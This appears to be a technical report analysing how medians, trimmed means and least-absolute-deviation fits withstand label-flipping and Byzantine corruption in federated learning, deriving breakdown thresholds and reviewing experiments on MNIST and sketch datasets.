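*Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) shows that, when the corrupted share shrinks as the sample grows, corrupted values cause the median's maximum error if they all lie slightly to one side of the honest centre. The paper calls this "an astonishingly modest contamination". Label flips are therefore close to the worst case for a median, but not for a mean.

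An attacker can do more damage by choosing which hospitals to corrupt. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) measures how far the median moves in rank and finds a maximum shift of ε/(2(1 − ε)) for ordinary contamination, the same as in the formula above. Against a "malicious" adversary, the maximum rises to ε. Reversing the hospitals with the highest honest slopes produces this larger shift, because it also removes the reports that would have kept the median higher. At ε = 0.4, this would raise the squared error in the example from 0.009 to 0.016.

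Flipped labels never move the estimate arbitrarily far, because the reversed hospitals all report values near −β. "Breakdown" at one half here means that the error jumps to about 4β² when the fraction of reversed hospitals reaches one half.

That jump is only abrupt if the honest and reversed reports form separate groups. When they overlap, m solves

(1 − ε)Φ((m − β)/s) + εΦ((m + β)/s) = ½.

If s is much larger than β, the median is close to (1 − 2ε)β, which is the mean. With s = β and ε = 0.4, the median is 0.27β and its squared error is 0.53β², compared with 0.64β² for the mean. Near ε = 0.5, the median's curve is only 1.4 times as steep as the mean's when s = β, but about 37 times as steep when s = β/3. When hospitals have very few patients, using the median therefore improves little on the mean, even if most of the hospitals are honest.

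The median is also less precise than the mean when no hospital is corrupted. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*, put its efficiency at 2/π, or about 64%, so a median of 20 hospitals is roughly as precise as a mean of 13. Their alternative starts from the median and corrects it by counting how many reports fall below several other quantiles, which raises the efficiency to as much as 95%. With s = 0.1 and 20 hospitals, using the plain median instead of the mean adds about 0.0003 to the squared error when no hospital is corrupted, whereas one reversed hospital adds 0.01 to the mean's squared error.

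A coordinate-wise median shifts each coefficient separately, and the squared errors add up. Suppose each hospital has 500 patients, S = σ² and there are 20 equally important, uncorrelated inputs. At ε = 0.4 the excess error is about 0.037S, compared with 0.002S for a single input. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves that the coordinate-wise median is not optimal under contamination, although it has the best possible rate on clean normal data. Tukey's median, which picks the point deepest inside the cloud of reports, is optimal in both cases.

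### From the mean to the median by trimming

Let τ be the share of reports that a trimmed mean drops at each end. Suppose the spread s is negligible, so a share ε of the reports equal −β and the rest equal β.

If ε ≤ τ, trimming removes every reversed report and the answer is β. If ε lies between τ and 1 − τ, a share ε − τ of reversed reports survives, together with a share 1 − τ − ε of honest ones. Their average is

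[(1 − τ − ε)β − (ε − τ)β] / (1 − 2τ) = β(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2τ),

and the excess error is

4S(ε − τ)²/(1 − 2τ)².

When ε is above 1 − τ, only reversed reports remain after trimming, and the trimmed mean is −β. Setting τ = 0 gives the mean's error of 4ε²S. As τ approaches one half, the error curve approaches the median's, which jumps at ε = 1/2. The table shows the excess error as a multiple of S.

| Corrupted share ε | τ = 0 (mean) | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ near 0.5 (median) |
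|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.78 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A rule tuned for 20% corruption thus starts to fail once corruption exceeds 20%, well below one half. With 20 hospitals and τ = 0.2, the rule drops four reports from each end, so four reversed hospitals cause no error. A fifth leaves one reversed report among the 12 that remain, and the answer falls to (11 − 1)/12, or 83%, of β. The error is still only 0.03S, but it then rises more steeply than the mean's error and equals it when half the hospitals are reversed. Beyond one half, heavier trimming increases the error, up to a maximum of 4S.

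When honest reports differ from one another, a trimmed mean has a small bias even for ε ≤ τ. It removes a share τ of the reports from each end. Those removed from the top are all honest, but some of those removed from the bottom are reversed, so fewer honest reports are lost there. With β = 1, s = 0.1 and τ = ε = 0.2, the squared error is about 0.002, roughly twice the median's.

### Absolute deviations on pooled rows

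Medians and trimmed means combine one report per hospital. When the rows are already in one table, the closest equivalent is least absolute deviations, which minimises the average of |y − x·b| instead of the average of its square. If the model is a single constant, the fitted value is the median of the labels. The method is older than least squares and goes back to Boscovich and Laplace in the 18th century (Karmalkar and Price, 2018, *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*).

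Without noise, honest rows have y = x·β and reversed rows have y = −x·β. For a fit b = kβ with k between −1 and 1, the average absolute error is proportional to

(1 − ε)(1 − k) + ε(1 + k) = 1 − (1 − 2ε)k.

This is a straight line in k for k from −1 to 1, so its minimum is at one end of that range. The fit is exactly β when fewer than half of the rows are reversed and exactly −β when more than half are. When half are reversed, the line is flat and every k in the range fits equally well.

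Noise rounds off this jump. With normally distributed inputs and noise, the error on an honest row is normal with variance σ² + (1 − k)²S, and on a reversed row with variance σ² + (1 + k)²S. The average absolute value of a normal variable is proportional to its standard deviation, so the method minimises

(1 − ε)√(σ² + (1 − k)²S) + ε√(σ² + (1 + k)²S).

Setting the derivative to zero gives k for any ε. Near one half the solution is approximately

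k = (1 − 2ε)(S + σ²)/σ².

The fit therefore passes through zero at one half and is (S + σ²)/σ² times as steep there as the least squares fit. This ratio is 2 when S = σ², but 101 when the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance. The table shows the excess error with unlimited data, as a multiple of S.

| Corrupted share ε | Least squares | Absolute deviations, σ² = S | Absolute deviations, σ² = S/100 |
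|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.008 |
| 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.86 | 3.7 |

When noise is low and ε is not too close to one half, the excess error is approximately σ²ε²/(1 − 2ε). Like the median's error, it depends on the noise but hardly on the size of the coefficients.

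Medical outcomes are usually noisy, so the column for σ² = S is more realistic for the hospitals, and there absolute deviations improve only modestly on least squares. The hospitals can do much better with the same rows if they know which rows came from the same hospital. With S = σ², one input and 100 patients per hospital, s is 0.1β, and at ε = 0.4 the median of the hospitals' fitted slopes has an excess error of 0.009S, compared with 0.41S for absolute deviations on the pooled rows. The median does better because each hospital's fit averages out most of the noise before the median is taken, whereas absolute deviations are fitted to individual rows with their full noise.

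In this calculation, when the flipped fraction is below one half, the fitted coefficient vector is too short but points in the right direction, as with pooled least squares. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, found the same kind of failure in a model where the number of inputs grows with the number of rows. Their outliers follow a rescaled version of the true model or have labels unrelated to the inputs, so their analysis doesn't cover exact reversals. They compared squared loss, absolute loss and Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared loss and large ones like absolute loss. With large samples, the fits missed the true model only because their coefficient vectors had the wrong length. Correcting the length requires clean validation data or outside knowledge of the right length. Choosing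 the length using data with the same outliers gives good predictions of more contaminated data, but can leave the estimate of the true model biased. For some amounts and strengths of contamination, an optimally tuned Huber loss did no better than squared loss.

### Why all these curves meet at one half

If the noise is symmetric, data from a true coefficient β with a share ε of hospitals reversed look exactly like data from a true coefficient −β with a share 1 − ε reversed. When ε is one half, both explanations have the same number of reversed hospitals, and data from more patients would not help distinguish them.

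Suppose a rule returns kβ on these data. Its excess error is (1 − k)²S if the true coefficient is β and (1 + k)²S if it is −β. These average (1 + k²)S, which is at least S, so no rule can guarantee an excess error below S when half the sources have flipped labels. A model that predicts the average for everyone has an excess error of S.

The same symmetry links each rule's error at a corrupted share of ε to its error at 1 − ε. Reversing every label reverses the answer of every rule above, so a rule that returns kβ at ε returns −kβ at 1 − ε. Plain averaging has k = 0.2 at 40% corruption, which gives excess errors of 0.64S at 40% and 1.44S at 60%. A rule with no excess error at 40% must have an excess error of 4S at 60%. A robust rule does well below one half only because it follows the larger group of sources, and the more closely it follows that group, the larger its error when that group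 has flipped labels.

The argument also applies to corruption other than flipped labels. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, give the same reason for the classical limit of one half in robust statistics, where an attacker can replace whole samples. Most theory assumes the corrupted share stays a fixed distance below one half, but *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies the best possible error for every share from zero up to one half.

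### When exact recovery stops

If the uncorrupted labels have no noise, a rule can recover the coefficients exactly even when some labels are corrupted. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, mapped where this stops by fitting least absolute deviations to data with very large errors in randomly chosen rows. They counted a fit as broken if fewer than six digits of the coefficients were right. The fits broke down abruptly at a share of bad rows that depended on the ratio of coefficients to rows. A few errors were enough when there were nearly as many coefficients as rows, but the threshold came close to 100% when there were many rows per coefficient.

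They then ran almost three million optimisations on a closely related problem, finding sparse solutions to systems with more unknowns than equations. The range over which success fell from certain to impossible narrowed in proportion to one over the square root of the problem size. As rows are added in pooled regression, the window around one half narrows at the same rate.

*Model Repair* (2020) proves that exact recovery remains possible with almost all labels corrupted, under conditions on the inputs and provided that the errors are independent of the inputs. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half, because no single wrong model fits rows with scattered errors. Flipping a label, however, adds an error of −2x·β, which the inputs determine completely, so the same wrong coefficients fit all the flipped rows.

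If an attacker can add any errors to the labels, counting rows gives the threshold for recovering the coefficients. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, consider m rows of normally distributed inputs, n coefficients and up to q corrupted labels. Two sets of coefficients can both explain the data if their predictions differ on at most 2q rows, because the attacker's errors can account for up to q mismatched labels under each set. The predictions then agree on at least m − 2q rows, and if m − 2q is at least n, the two sets must be identical.

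Exact recovery is therefore possible in principle when q ≤ (m − n)/2. With 20 coefficients, this allows 40 corrupted labels in 100 rows, or 4,990 (49.9%) in 10,000 rows. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that this was already known. They show that with one more corrupted label, the data no longer guarantee recovery of even a single weighted sum of the coefficients. These limits assume unlimited computing time.

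The all-or-nothing result depends on every row being different. When a design repeats the same few measurements, a quantity survives if more than 2q rows measure it, since most of those rows must have uncorrupted labels. In one simulation, Halder and colleagues drew 3,600 rows at random from 512 possible measurements, about seven of each on average. Only one quantity could survive eight corrupted labels, and none could survive nine.

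If the trainer knows that sign flips are the only possible fault, the threshold is exactly one half for any number of coefficients n, provided there are at least 2n − 1 rows in general position, meaning that any n of them determine the coefficients. Suppose another model w also fits every row up to a sign flip. On each row, w must predict either the same value as the true model β or its opposite. Among 2n − 1 rows, at least n must fall in the same case, which is enough to force w = β or w = −β, so the only possible alternative to the true model is its full reversal.

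An attacker who chooses rows by their inputs can break least absolute deviations by corrupting fewer labels than random reversal would require. Karmalkar and Price prove that with normally distributed inputs the method tolerates any corruption of up to about 23.9% of the labels, and that this limit is tight. The 23.9% of rows with the largest predictions contribute half of the average absolute error, so reversing them has the same effect as reversing a random half of the rows. Minimising a power of the error smaller than one raises the limit towards one half, but the computation then appears intractable.

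### Error rates below the threshold

Real data are noisy, so robust rules leave some error even when most sources are honest. Yin and colleagues work out how this error depends on the number of hospitals m, the number of patients n at each and the corrupted share ε. They measure the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, which has to be squared for comparison with the excess error. With constants, logarithms and the number of coefficients left out, their limits are:

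| Rule | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Median of gradients in each round | ε/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n |
| Trimmed mean of gradients in each round | ε/√n + 1/√(nm) |
| Median of fitted models, one round | ε/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n |

The term ε/√n comes from the shift in the median described at the start of this section. For small ε, that shift is proportional to sε, and s is proportional to 1/√n. Adding patients to each hospital reduces this term, but adding hospitals does not if the corrupted share stays the same. The term 1/√(nm) is ordinary sampling error. The median's limits have an extra 1/n because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This extra term does not change the rate when each hospital has at least about as many patients as there are hospitals. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than ε/√n + 1/√(nm), so the trimmed mean has the best possible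 rate.

To reach this error rate, the trimmed mean needs a trimming share τ between ε and one half. This matches the curve derived above, where damage starts at ε = τ. Any upper limit on ε that is below one half can serve as τ, although a limit that is too high can make the result less precise. The median doesn't need an estimate of ε, and it tolerates gradients with heavier tails.

How much bias a corrupted fraction ε of reports can add undetected depends on how variable the honest reports are. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives the unavoidable bias, in standard deviations and up to constants, as ε for normal data, ε√log(1/ε) for data with similarly thin tails, and √ε for data assumed only to have finite variance. At ε = 0.1 these are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.32. A slope fitted to hundreds of patients usually has a nearly normal distribution,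 which favours combining hospitals' fitted models over working with individual rows of data.

Earlier methods had weaker guarantees. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) averages the reports within batches of sources, then takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Averaging reduces noise, but one bad source can spoil its whole batch. If 20 hospitals form ten pairs, five hospitals with reversed labels in different pairs spoil half of the batches, whereas a median of the individual reports withstands nine such hospitals. The method's error limit grows with √ε/√n, where ε is the corrupted share of sources, and this is larger than ε/√n when ε is small.

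The guarantees of Yin and colleagues weaken as the corrupted share nears one half. For the median of fitted models, they require

ε + √(log(nmd)/(2m(1 − ε))) + C/√n ≤ ½ − g,

where d is the number of coefficients, C depends on the data and g is a positive safety gap. The error limit is then multiplied by a factor that is 4 for g = 1/6, 5.7 for g = 0.1 and 38 for g = 0.01. This factor is one over the height of the normal curve at the point with a share g beyond it. Reports are sparse in the tail, so moving the median by one rank there changes its value a great deal.

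For a small group of hospitals, the condition is too strict to be useful. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients each and one coefficient, the square root alone is 0.48 when no hospital has reversed labels. One reversed hospital brings the first two terms to 0.54, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the direct calculation shows that a median still works well with nine reversed hospitals. Even with C set to zero, the theorem would require at least 73 hospitals to cover a corrupted share of 20%. The condition is this strict partly because the theorem allows for sources that send arbitrary messages and holds with high probability for every coefficient at once.

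Yin and colleagues also tested their rules in 2018 on MNIST digits, with corrupted machines that replaced each label y by 9 − y.

| Model and corrupted machines | Mean, no corruption | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

The median and the trimmed mean recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases. The mean lost 11 points with only 5% of machines corrupted, much more than the theory of pooled regression suggests when 95% of the labels for every digit are still correct. Training may have stopped early, since logistic regression reached 91.8% accuracy without corruption in the one-round experiment. The trimming share was set equal to the true corrupted share, and no experiment had more than 10% corruption, so these results don't test the jump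 at one half.

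## Finding the share of corruption that sets the threshold

The error curves above depend on a single corrupted share, ε, because the hospitals all had the same number of patients and took part in every round of training. Real sources differ in size and in what their data cover, and a federated server often receives updates from only a few of them at a time. The share of sources with flipped labels can then be very different from the share that determines whether a rule fails. Formulas and numbers without a named source were calculated for this report.

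### Sources, rows and information

Suppose the three largest of the 20 hospitals treat 60% of all patients, the 11 smallest treat 20%, and each hospital has enough patients to estimate its own coefficients well. The table compares reversing the labels at the three largest with reversing them at the 11 smallest.

| Reversed hospitals | Share of hospitals | Share of patients | Excess error, pooled regression | Excess error, median of hospitals' fits |
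|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 largest | 15% | 60% | 1.44S | about 0 |
| 11 smallest | 55% | 20% | 0.16S | about 4S |

The threshold for pooled regression depends on the share of patients with flipped labels, while the threshold for the median depends on the share of hospitals with flipped labels. The median therefore handles a few large corrupted hospitals well but fails when many small ones are corrupted, and pooled regression does the reverse. FedAvg with weights proportional to hospital size behaves like pooled regression here.

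Even the share of patients can be the wrong number. When inputs are uncorrelated, pooling multiplies the coefficient of each input by 1 − 2w, where w is the reversed hospitals' share of that input's total variation (the sum of its squared deviations from the mean). In the earlier example, where five of the 20 hospitals had reversed labels and four times the usual variance of age, those five held

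w = (5 × 4) / (15 × 1 + 5 × 4) = 57%

of the variation in age, which is why the coefficient of age had the wrong sign at ε = 0.25. A hospital whose patients are all the same age has no influence on that coefficient, whether its labels are right or wrong.

### Circles relabelled as donuts

Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the same effect in classification. They started with an image model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy, and trained only its last linear layer for 50 rounds of FedAvg on ten clients. Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, and the mix of classes varied widely between clients. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts but otherwise followed the protocol. The last column gives the results of the same attacks when the server also used a trusted dataset.

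| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches | Share of circles relabelled | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, trusted dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Under FedAvg, attack success rises with the share of circles relabelled, but not consistently with the share of clients corrupted or of all sketches relabelled. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that FedAvg on a frozen model approximately minimises the loss on all clients' pooled data, which favours labelling circles "donut" only when most of the pooled circles carry that label. For an attack on one class, the flipped share of that class is therefore the number to compare with one half.

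Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients at random for each run, and the groups of three and five had only one client in common. The fall from 12.6% to 0.6% between those runs therefore doesn't mean that two extra attackers weakened the attack. If the group of five had included the whole group of three, it would have held at least 64.3% of the circles.

The results are consistent with a threshold at one half but do not establish where it is, because no run had a relabelled share between 21.4% and 64.3%. Each setting also had only one run, with a fixed random seed. The 12.6% is 63 of 500 test circles, compared with three without an attack. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in which test images were chosen, but another random division of the sketches among clients could give a different figure.

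The 12.6% rate is surprisingly low, because a model trained to completion on plentiful data with most circles relabelled should call nearly every circle a donut. Training had not finished, since the rate was 11.8% at round 40 and still rising slowly. Perifanis and Pavlidis had also given the clients unusual sketches, the ones on which the starting model had the highest loss, so the model could probably learn to call odd circles donuts while still recognising ordinary ones. Of the 500 test circles, 403 came from the model's original training data, which may have made its predictions for them harder to flip. When all ten clients were malicious, attack success passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7.

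A second attack in the same study had no such threshold. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts. The success rate was the share of test sketches of other objects that the model classified as donuts when the pattern was added. It rose from 0.7% when 2% of all training sketches carried the pattern to 21.9% at 6.8%, 31.3% at 10% and 54.7% at 20%. This is probably because honest clients had no sketches with the pattern, so they supplied no correct labels for the attackers to outnumber.

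Perifanis and Pavlidis kept a trusted dataset of 1,000 correctly labelled sketches at the server. The server gave more weight to client updates that agreed with an update computed on those sketches. With three malicious clients, this cut their share of the total weight from 34.3% to 19.0%, and their attack success fell almost to the background rate. With ten malicious clients, it only delayed the attack, which passed 80% success in round 9 instead of round 7. The trusted sketches came from the same collection as the test sketches, which favours the defence, and the attackers did not try to evade it.

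### Many lightly flipped sources or a few heavily flipped ones

So far, every label in a corrupted source has been flipped. Suppose instead that a fraction c of equally large sources are corrupted, and that each has a random fraction ℓ of its labels flipped. The flipped share of all labels is then cℓ. The coefficients of a pooled regression tend to (1 − 2cℓ)β, so they depend only on this product. A median of the sources' separate fits also depends on how the flips are spread across sources. Each corrupted source's fit is about (1 − 2ℓ)β, so the median stays near β while c is below one half and moves to about (1 − 2ℓ)β when c is above it. The table shows two ways to flip 24% of all labels.

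| Corrupted sources | Labels flipped at each | Excess error, pooled | Excess error, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.23S | about 0 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.23S | about 0.36S |

An attacker facing a median should therefore spread the flips over many sources. The median also gives no protection against a mistake that affects every source a little, such as an ambiguous instruction to annotators.

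Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, tested this trade-off on MNIST digits with seven types of model. They divided the digits equally among ten or 100 clients. For each model and number of clients, they tested every combination of c and ℓ from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then compared combinations with the same overall flipped share, such as 40% of clients flipping 20% of their labels and 20% of clients flipping 40%.

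Which attack reduced accuracy more depended on the model. Multinomial logistic regression lost more accuracy when a few clients flipped many labels. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, lost more when many clients flipped a few labels each. A convolutional network did too, but the difference was smaller. For a support vector classifier, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, the spread of the flips across clients made almost no difference.

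All four models used FedAvg, for which the least squares calculation predicts no difference between the two attacks. That prediction held only for the support vector classifier. The differences in the other three models must come from their loss functions and from the training procedure, in which each client made several passes over its own data before the server averaged the results. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the pattern but don't explain its cause. For each model, they also plotted whichever of the ten-client and 100-client results looked smoother, so comparisons between models may mix the two settings. The results are still a reason to record both c and ℓ, because two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce models of different accuracy.

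### When only some sources take part in each round

When a server draws a random subset of sources in each round, the share that matters is the corrupted share of the draw. If f of N sources are corrupted and the server draws k of them, the chance of drawing exactly i corrupted sources is

C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 40 of 100 sources corrupted and ten drawn, adding up the cases from i = 6 to 10 gives a strict corrupted majority in 15.4% of rounds. Another 20.8% of rounds are exact ties. The table shows how the chance of a strict majority depends on the size of the draw and the length of training, if each round's draw is independent.

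| Corrupted sources out of 100 | Draw of 10, one round | Draw of 10, at least once in 500 rounds | Draw of 20, one round | Draw of 20, at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 86% | 0.008% | 4% |
| 30 | 3.9% | nearly 100% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 40 | 15% | nearly 100% | 10% | nearly 100% |

In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) derive the same formula for sources that come and go, such as satellites moving in and out of range. They point out that a round with too many corrupted sources violates the assumption behind a robust rule but does not necessarily ruin the model. In real systems, the rounds may also depend on one another, because the same satellites tend to be in range together.

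The harm from such a round depends on the kind of corruption. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a majority of Byzantine sources can destroy the whole training run in one round. Sources with flipped labels only pull the model towards −β for that round, and later rounds can pull it back.

A simple model of one coefficient shows the result. Suppose the server takes the median of ten gradients in each round, 40 of the 100 sources have reversed labels, and honest sources hardly differ. The median pulls the coefficient towards β in 64% of rounds, towards −β in 15%, and towards zero in the 21% that are ties. If each round moves the model only a little, the coefficient settles near

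(0.64 − 0.15)β ≈ 0.48β (from unrounded shares),

with an excess error of about 0.27S. A median over all 100 sources would have almost no error at this corrupted share, and plain averaging would have 0.64S. Random draws thus turn the median's abrupt failure at one half into a gradual loss of accuracy that starts well below it.

If each source instead trains to completion in every round, the final model depends only on the last draw. The expected excess error of the median is then 0.82S, slightly worse than the 0.73S from averaging the same ten fits. Small steps are safer here because they average over many draws.

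Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many sources a server should draw. With b Byzantine sources out of n, T rounds and a desired probability p that no round has too many of them, a sufficient number is

ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2, with D = ½ ln(n/(2b)) + ½ ln(n/(2(n − b))),

after rounding the fraction up. D measures how far the corrupted share is from one half, and it shrinks quickly as the share approaches that point. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the formula gives 26 sources if 10% are Byzantine, 57 if 20% are and about 600 if 40% are. A system with only 100 sources, 40 of them corrupted, would have to use all of them in every round.

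Even when the server draws enough sources, the rule must tolerate a larger corrupted share than the whole population has, because it must work in the worst round. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, 15 of 150 sources were Byzantine and the server drew 26. To be safe in all 500 rounds, the rule had to tolerate 11 Byzantine sources among the 26, or 42%, although the share in the whole population was 10%. The researchers also trained a neural network on handwritten characters with 30 of 150 sources Byzantine, and training failed when the server drew fewer than 30. The formula gives a sufficient number, 57, which is cautious here.

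Corrupted sources may also be present more often than honest ones. If corrupted sources take part with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, Maric and Abbas give the expected corrupted share among participants as

f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H).

If 20 of 100 sources are corrupted and always available, and the 80 honest sources are each available a fifth of the time, corrupted sources make up 20/(20 + 16), or 56%, of the available sources on average. Attackers could arrange this, but it could also happen by accident, for example if the hospitals with the most reliable connections all use the same faulty export software. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server wait until enough sources have responded and limit the weight of sources that take part unusually often.

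Other proposals aim to tolerate corrupted rounds. *Theoretical Foundations* limits how much change any source can cause between rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that when a round has a Byzantine majority, no rule can reliably separate honest from Byzantine updates using only what the server received in that round. Its method therefore also uses updates from earlier rounds. According to the paper, earlier methods that tolerate such rounds are inefficient for deep learning because they need large batches of data or a gradient over each source's full dataset.

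### Differences between honest sources lower the threshold

If all sources take part in every round and the rule counts them equally, the threshold can still be below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that when honest sources' data differ in a particular way, the breakdown point falls to

1/(2 + B²).

The number B describes how disagreement among honest sources grows during training. Let gᵢ be the gradient from honest source i and ḡ the average of the honest gradients. The assumption is that, for every possible model,

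average of |gᵢ − ḡ|² ≤ G² + B²|ḡ|².

G² limits the disagreement that remains when the shared model is as good as possible and ḡ is zero. B² limits how much the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory mostly assumed B = 0, which fails even for least squares. Allouah and colleagues show this with two sources of one data point each. One source's gradient equals the coefficient θ and the other's is always zero, so their disagreement, θ²/4, has no upper limit. The average gradient is θ/2, so this example has G = 0 and B² = 1.

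For the hospitals, G and B correspond to two separate kinds of heterogeneity. With one input and little noise, hospital i has the gradient vᵢ(b − cᵢ), where vᵢ is the variance of the input among its patients and cᵢ is its true coefficient. If the hospitals share the same variance but have different coefficients, their disagreement is the same for every b, so B = 0 and only G is positive. If they share the same coefficient but have different variances, the disagreement is proportional to the squared average gradient, which gives G = 0 and

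B² = (variance of the vᵢ) / (average of the vᵢ)².

If the input varies four times as much at half of the honest hospitals as at the other half, B² is 0.36 and the threshold is 42%. More extreme differences lower it further. Suppose the input varies among patients at only a share s of the honest hospitals and is constant at the rest. Then B² = (1 − s)/s, and the threshold becomes

1/(2 + B²) = s/(1 + s).

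At this threshold, there are as many corrupted hospitals as honest hospitals with any information about the coefficient. With s = 1/3, B² is 2 and the threshold is one quarter. Out of 20 hospitals, five are then corrupted, five are honest and informative, and ten are honest but have no data relevant to the coefficient. The honest hospitals' 15-to-5 majority therefore doesn't help in estimating it.

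Flipped labels are enough to reach the threshold in this example. If the five corrupted hospitals have reversed labels and the same variation in the input as the five informative honest ones, the data fit β and −β equally well. No rule can then guarantee an excess error below S, by the same argument that gave the limit of one half, even though only a quarter of the hospitals are corrupted.

### The proof in two scenarios

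The general proof relies on a similar ambiguity. Allouah and colleagues divide n sources into three groups, with f the number of corrupted sources:

- The first f sources have a steep loss that is lowest at some point z.
- The middle n − 2f sources have a shallow loss that is lowest at 0.
- The last f sources have a steep loss that is lowest at 0.

In the first scenario, the last f sources are corrupted but behave exactly like honest sources with the loss described. The average loss of the remaining, honest sources is lowest somewhere between 0 and z. The shallower the middle group's loss, the closer this point is to z. In the second scenario, the first f sources are corrupted, and the average loss of the honest sources is lowest at 0.

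The server receives the same reports in both scenarios, so any given rule must return the same model in both. If the best points of the two scenarios are a distance d apart, that model is at least d/2 from one of them. The damage therefore depends on how large d can be while honest sources still satisfy the limits set by G and B.

Below the threshold, B limits how shallow the middle group can be compared with the steep groups. With 20 sources, four of them corrupted, and B² = 2, the proof uses a middle group whose curvature is one ninth of the others'. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the middle group can be arbitrarily close to flat. The point z can then be arbitrarily far away, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

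Below the threshold, the same construction gives a minimum error. For every algorithm, there are honest losses for which the honest sources' average loss ends above its lowest possible value by at least

fG² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)),

where μ is the minimum curvature of that average loss. In linear regression with half the mean squared error as the loss, this gap is half the excess error. For 20 sources and B² = 2, it is

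- two corrupted: 2G² / (8μ × 12) ≈ 0.021 G²/μ
- four corrupted: 4G² / (8μ × 4) = 0.125 G²/μ.

| Corrupted sources out of 20 | Minimum gap when B² = 0 | Minimum gap when B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 G²/μ | 0.021 G²/μ |
| 4 | 0.042 G²/μ | 0.125 G²/μ |
| 5 | 0.063 G²/μ | no finite value |
| 9 | 0.563 G²/μ | no finite value |

B has little effect when two sources are corrupted. Increasing the number of corrupted sources from two to four multiplies the minimum by six when B² = 2, but by only 2.7 when B² = 0.

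Allouah and colleagues also prove a nearly matching guarantee for gradient descent with a robust rule. It holds if κB² < 1, where κ is the rule's worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest reports. With the best possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f) as given in the first section, this condition again gives the threshold 1/(2 + B²). They know of no rule that attains this κ exactly, so the guarantees for existing rules hold only up to a somewhat smaller share of corruption. In the guarantee, corruption also slows training by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²). With four corrupted sources, B² = 2 and the best κ, this factor is three.

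The threshold describes the worst case among all problems with a given B, so a particular dataset may tolerate more corruption. B is hard to know. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give the safe value B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest source's loss. This value is never less than 1, so it puts the threshold at one third or lower even for identical hospitals, whose true B is zero. In experiments, they estimated B from honest gradients at 101 points along a line, but a trainer who doesn't know which sources are honest can't do this.

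### A measured failure at one quarter

Allouah and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST with a logistic regression model. Ten honest sources each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers joined them. The server used a trimmed mean, Krum, a coordinate-wise median or a geometric median. Before applying any of these rules, it averaged each report with its nearest neighbours, which makes honest reports more alike. All four combinations failed once the corrupted share passed one quarter, which happens when the number of attackers rises from three (3 of 13 sources, or 23%) to four (4 of 14, or 29%).

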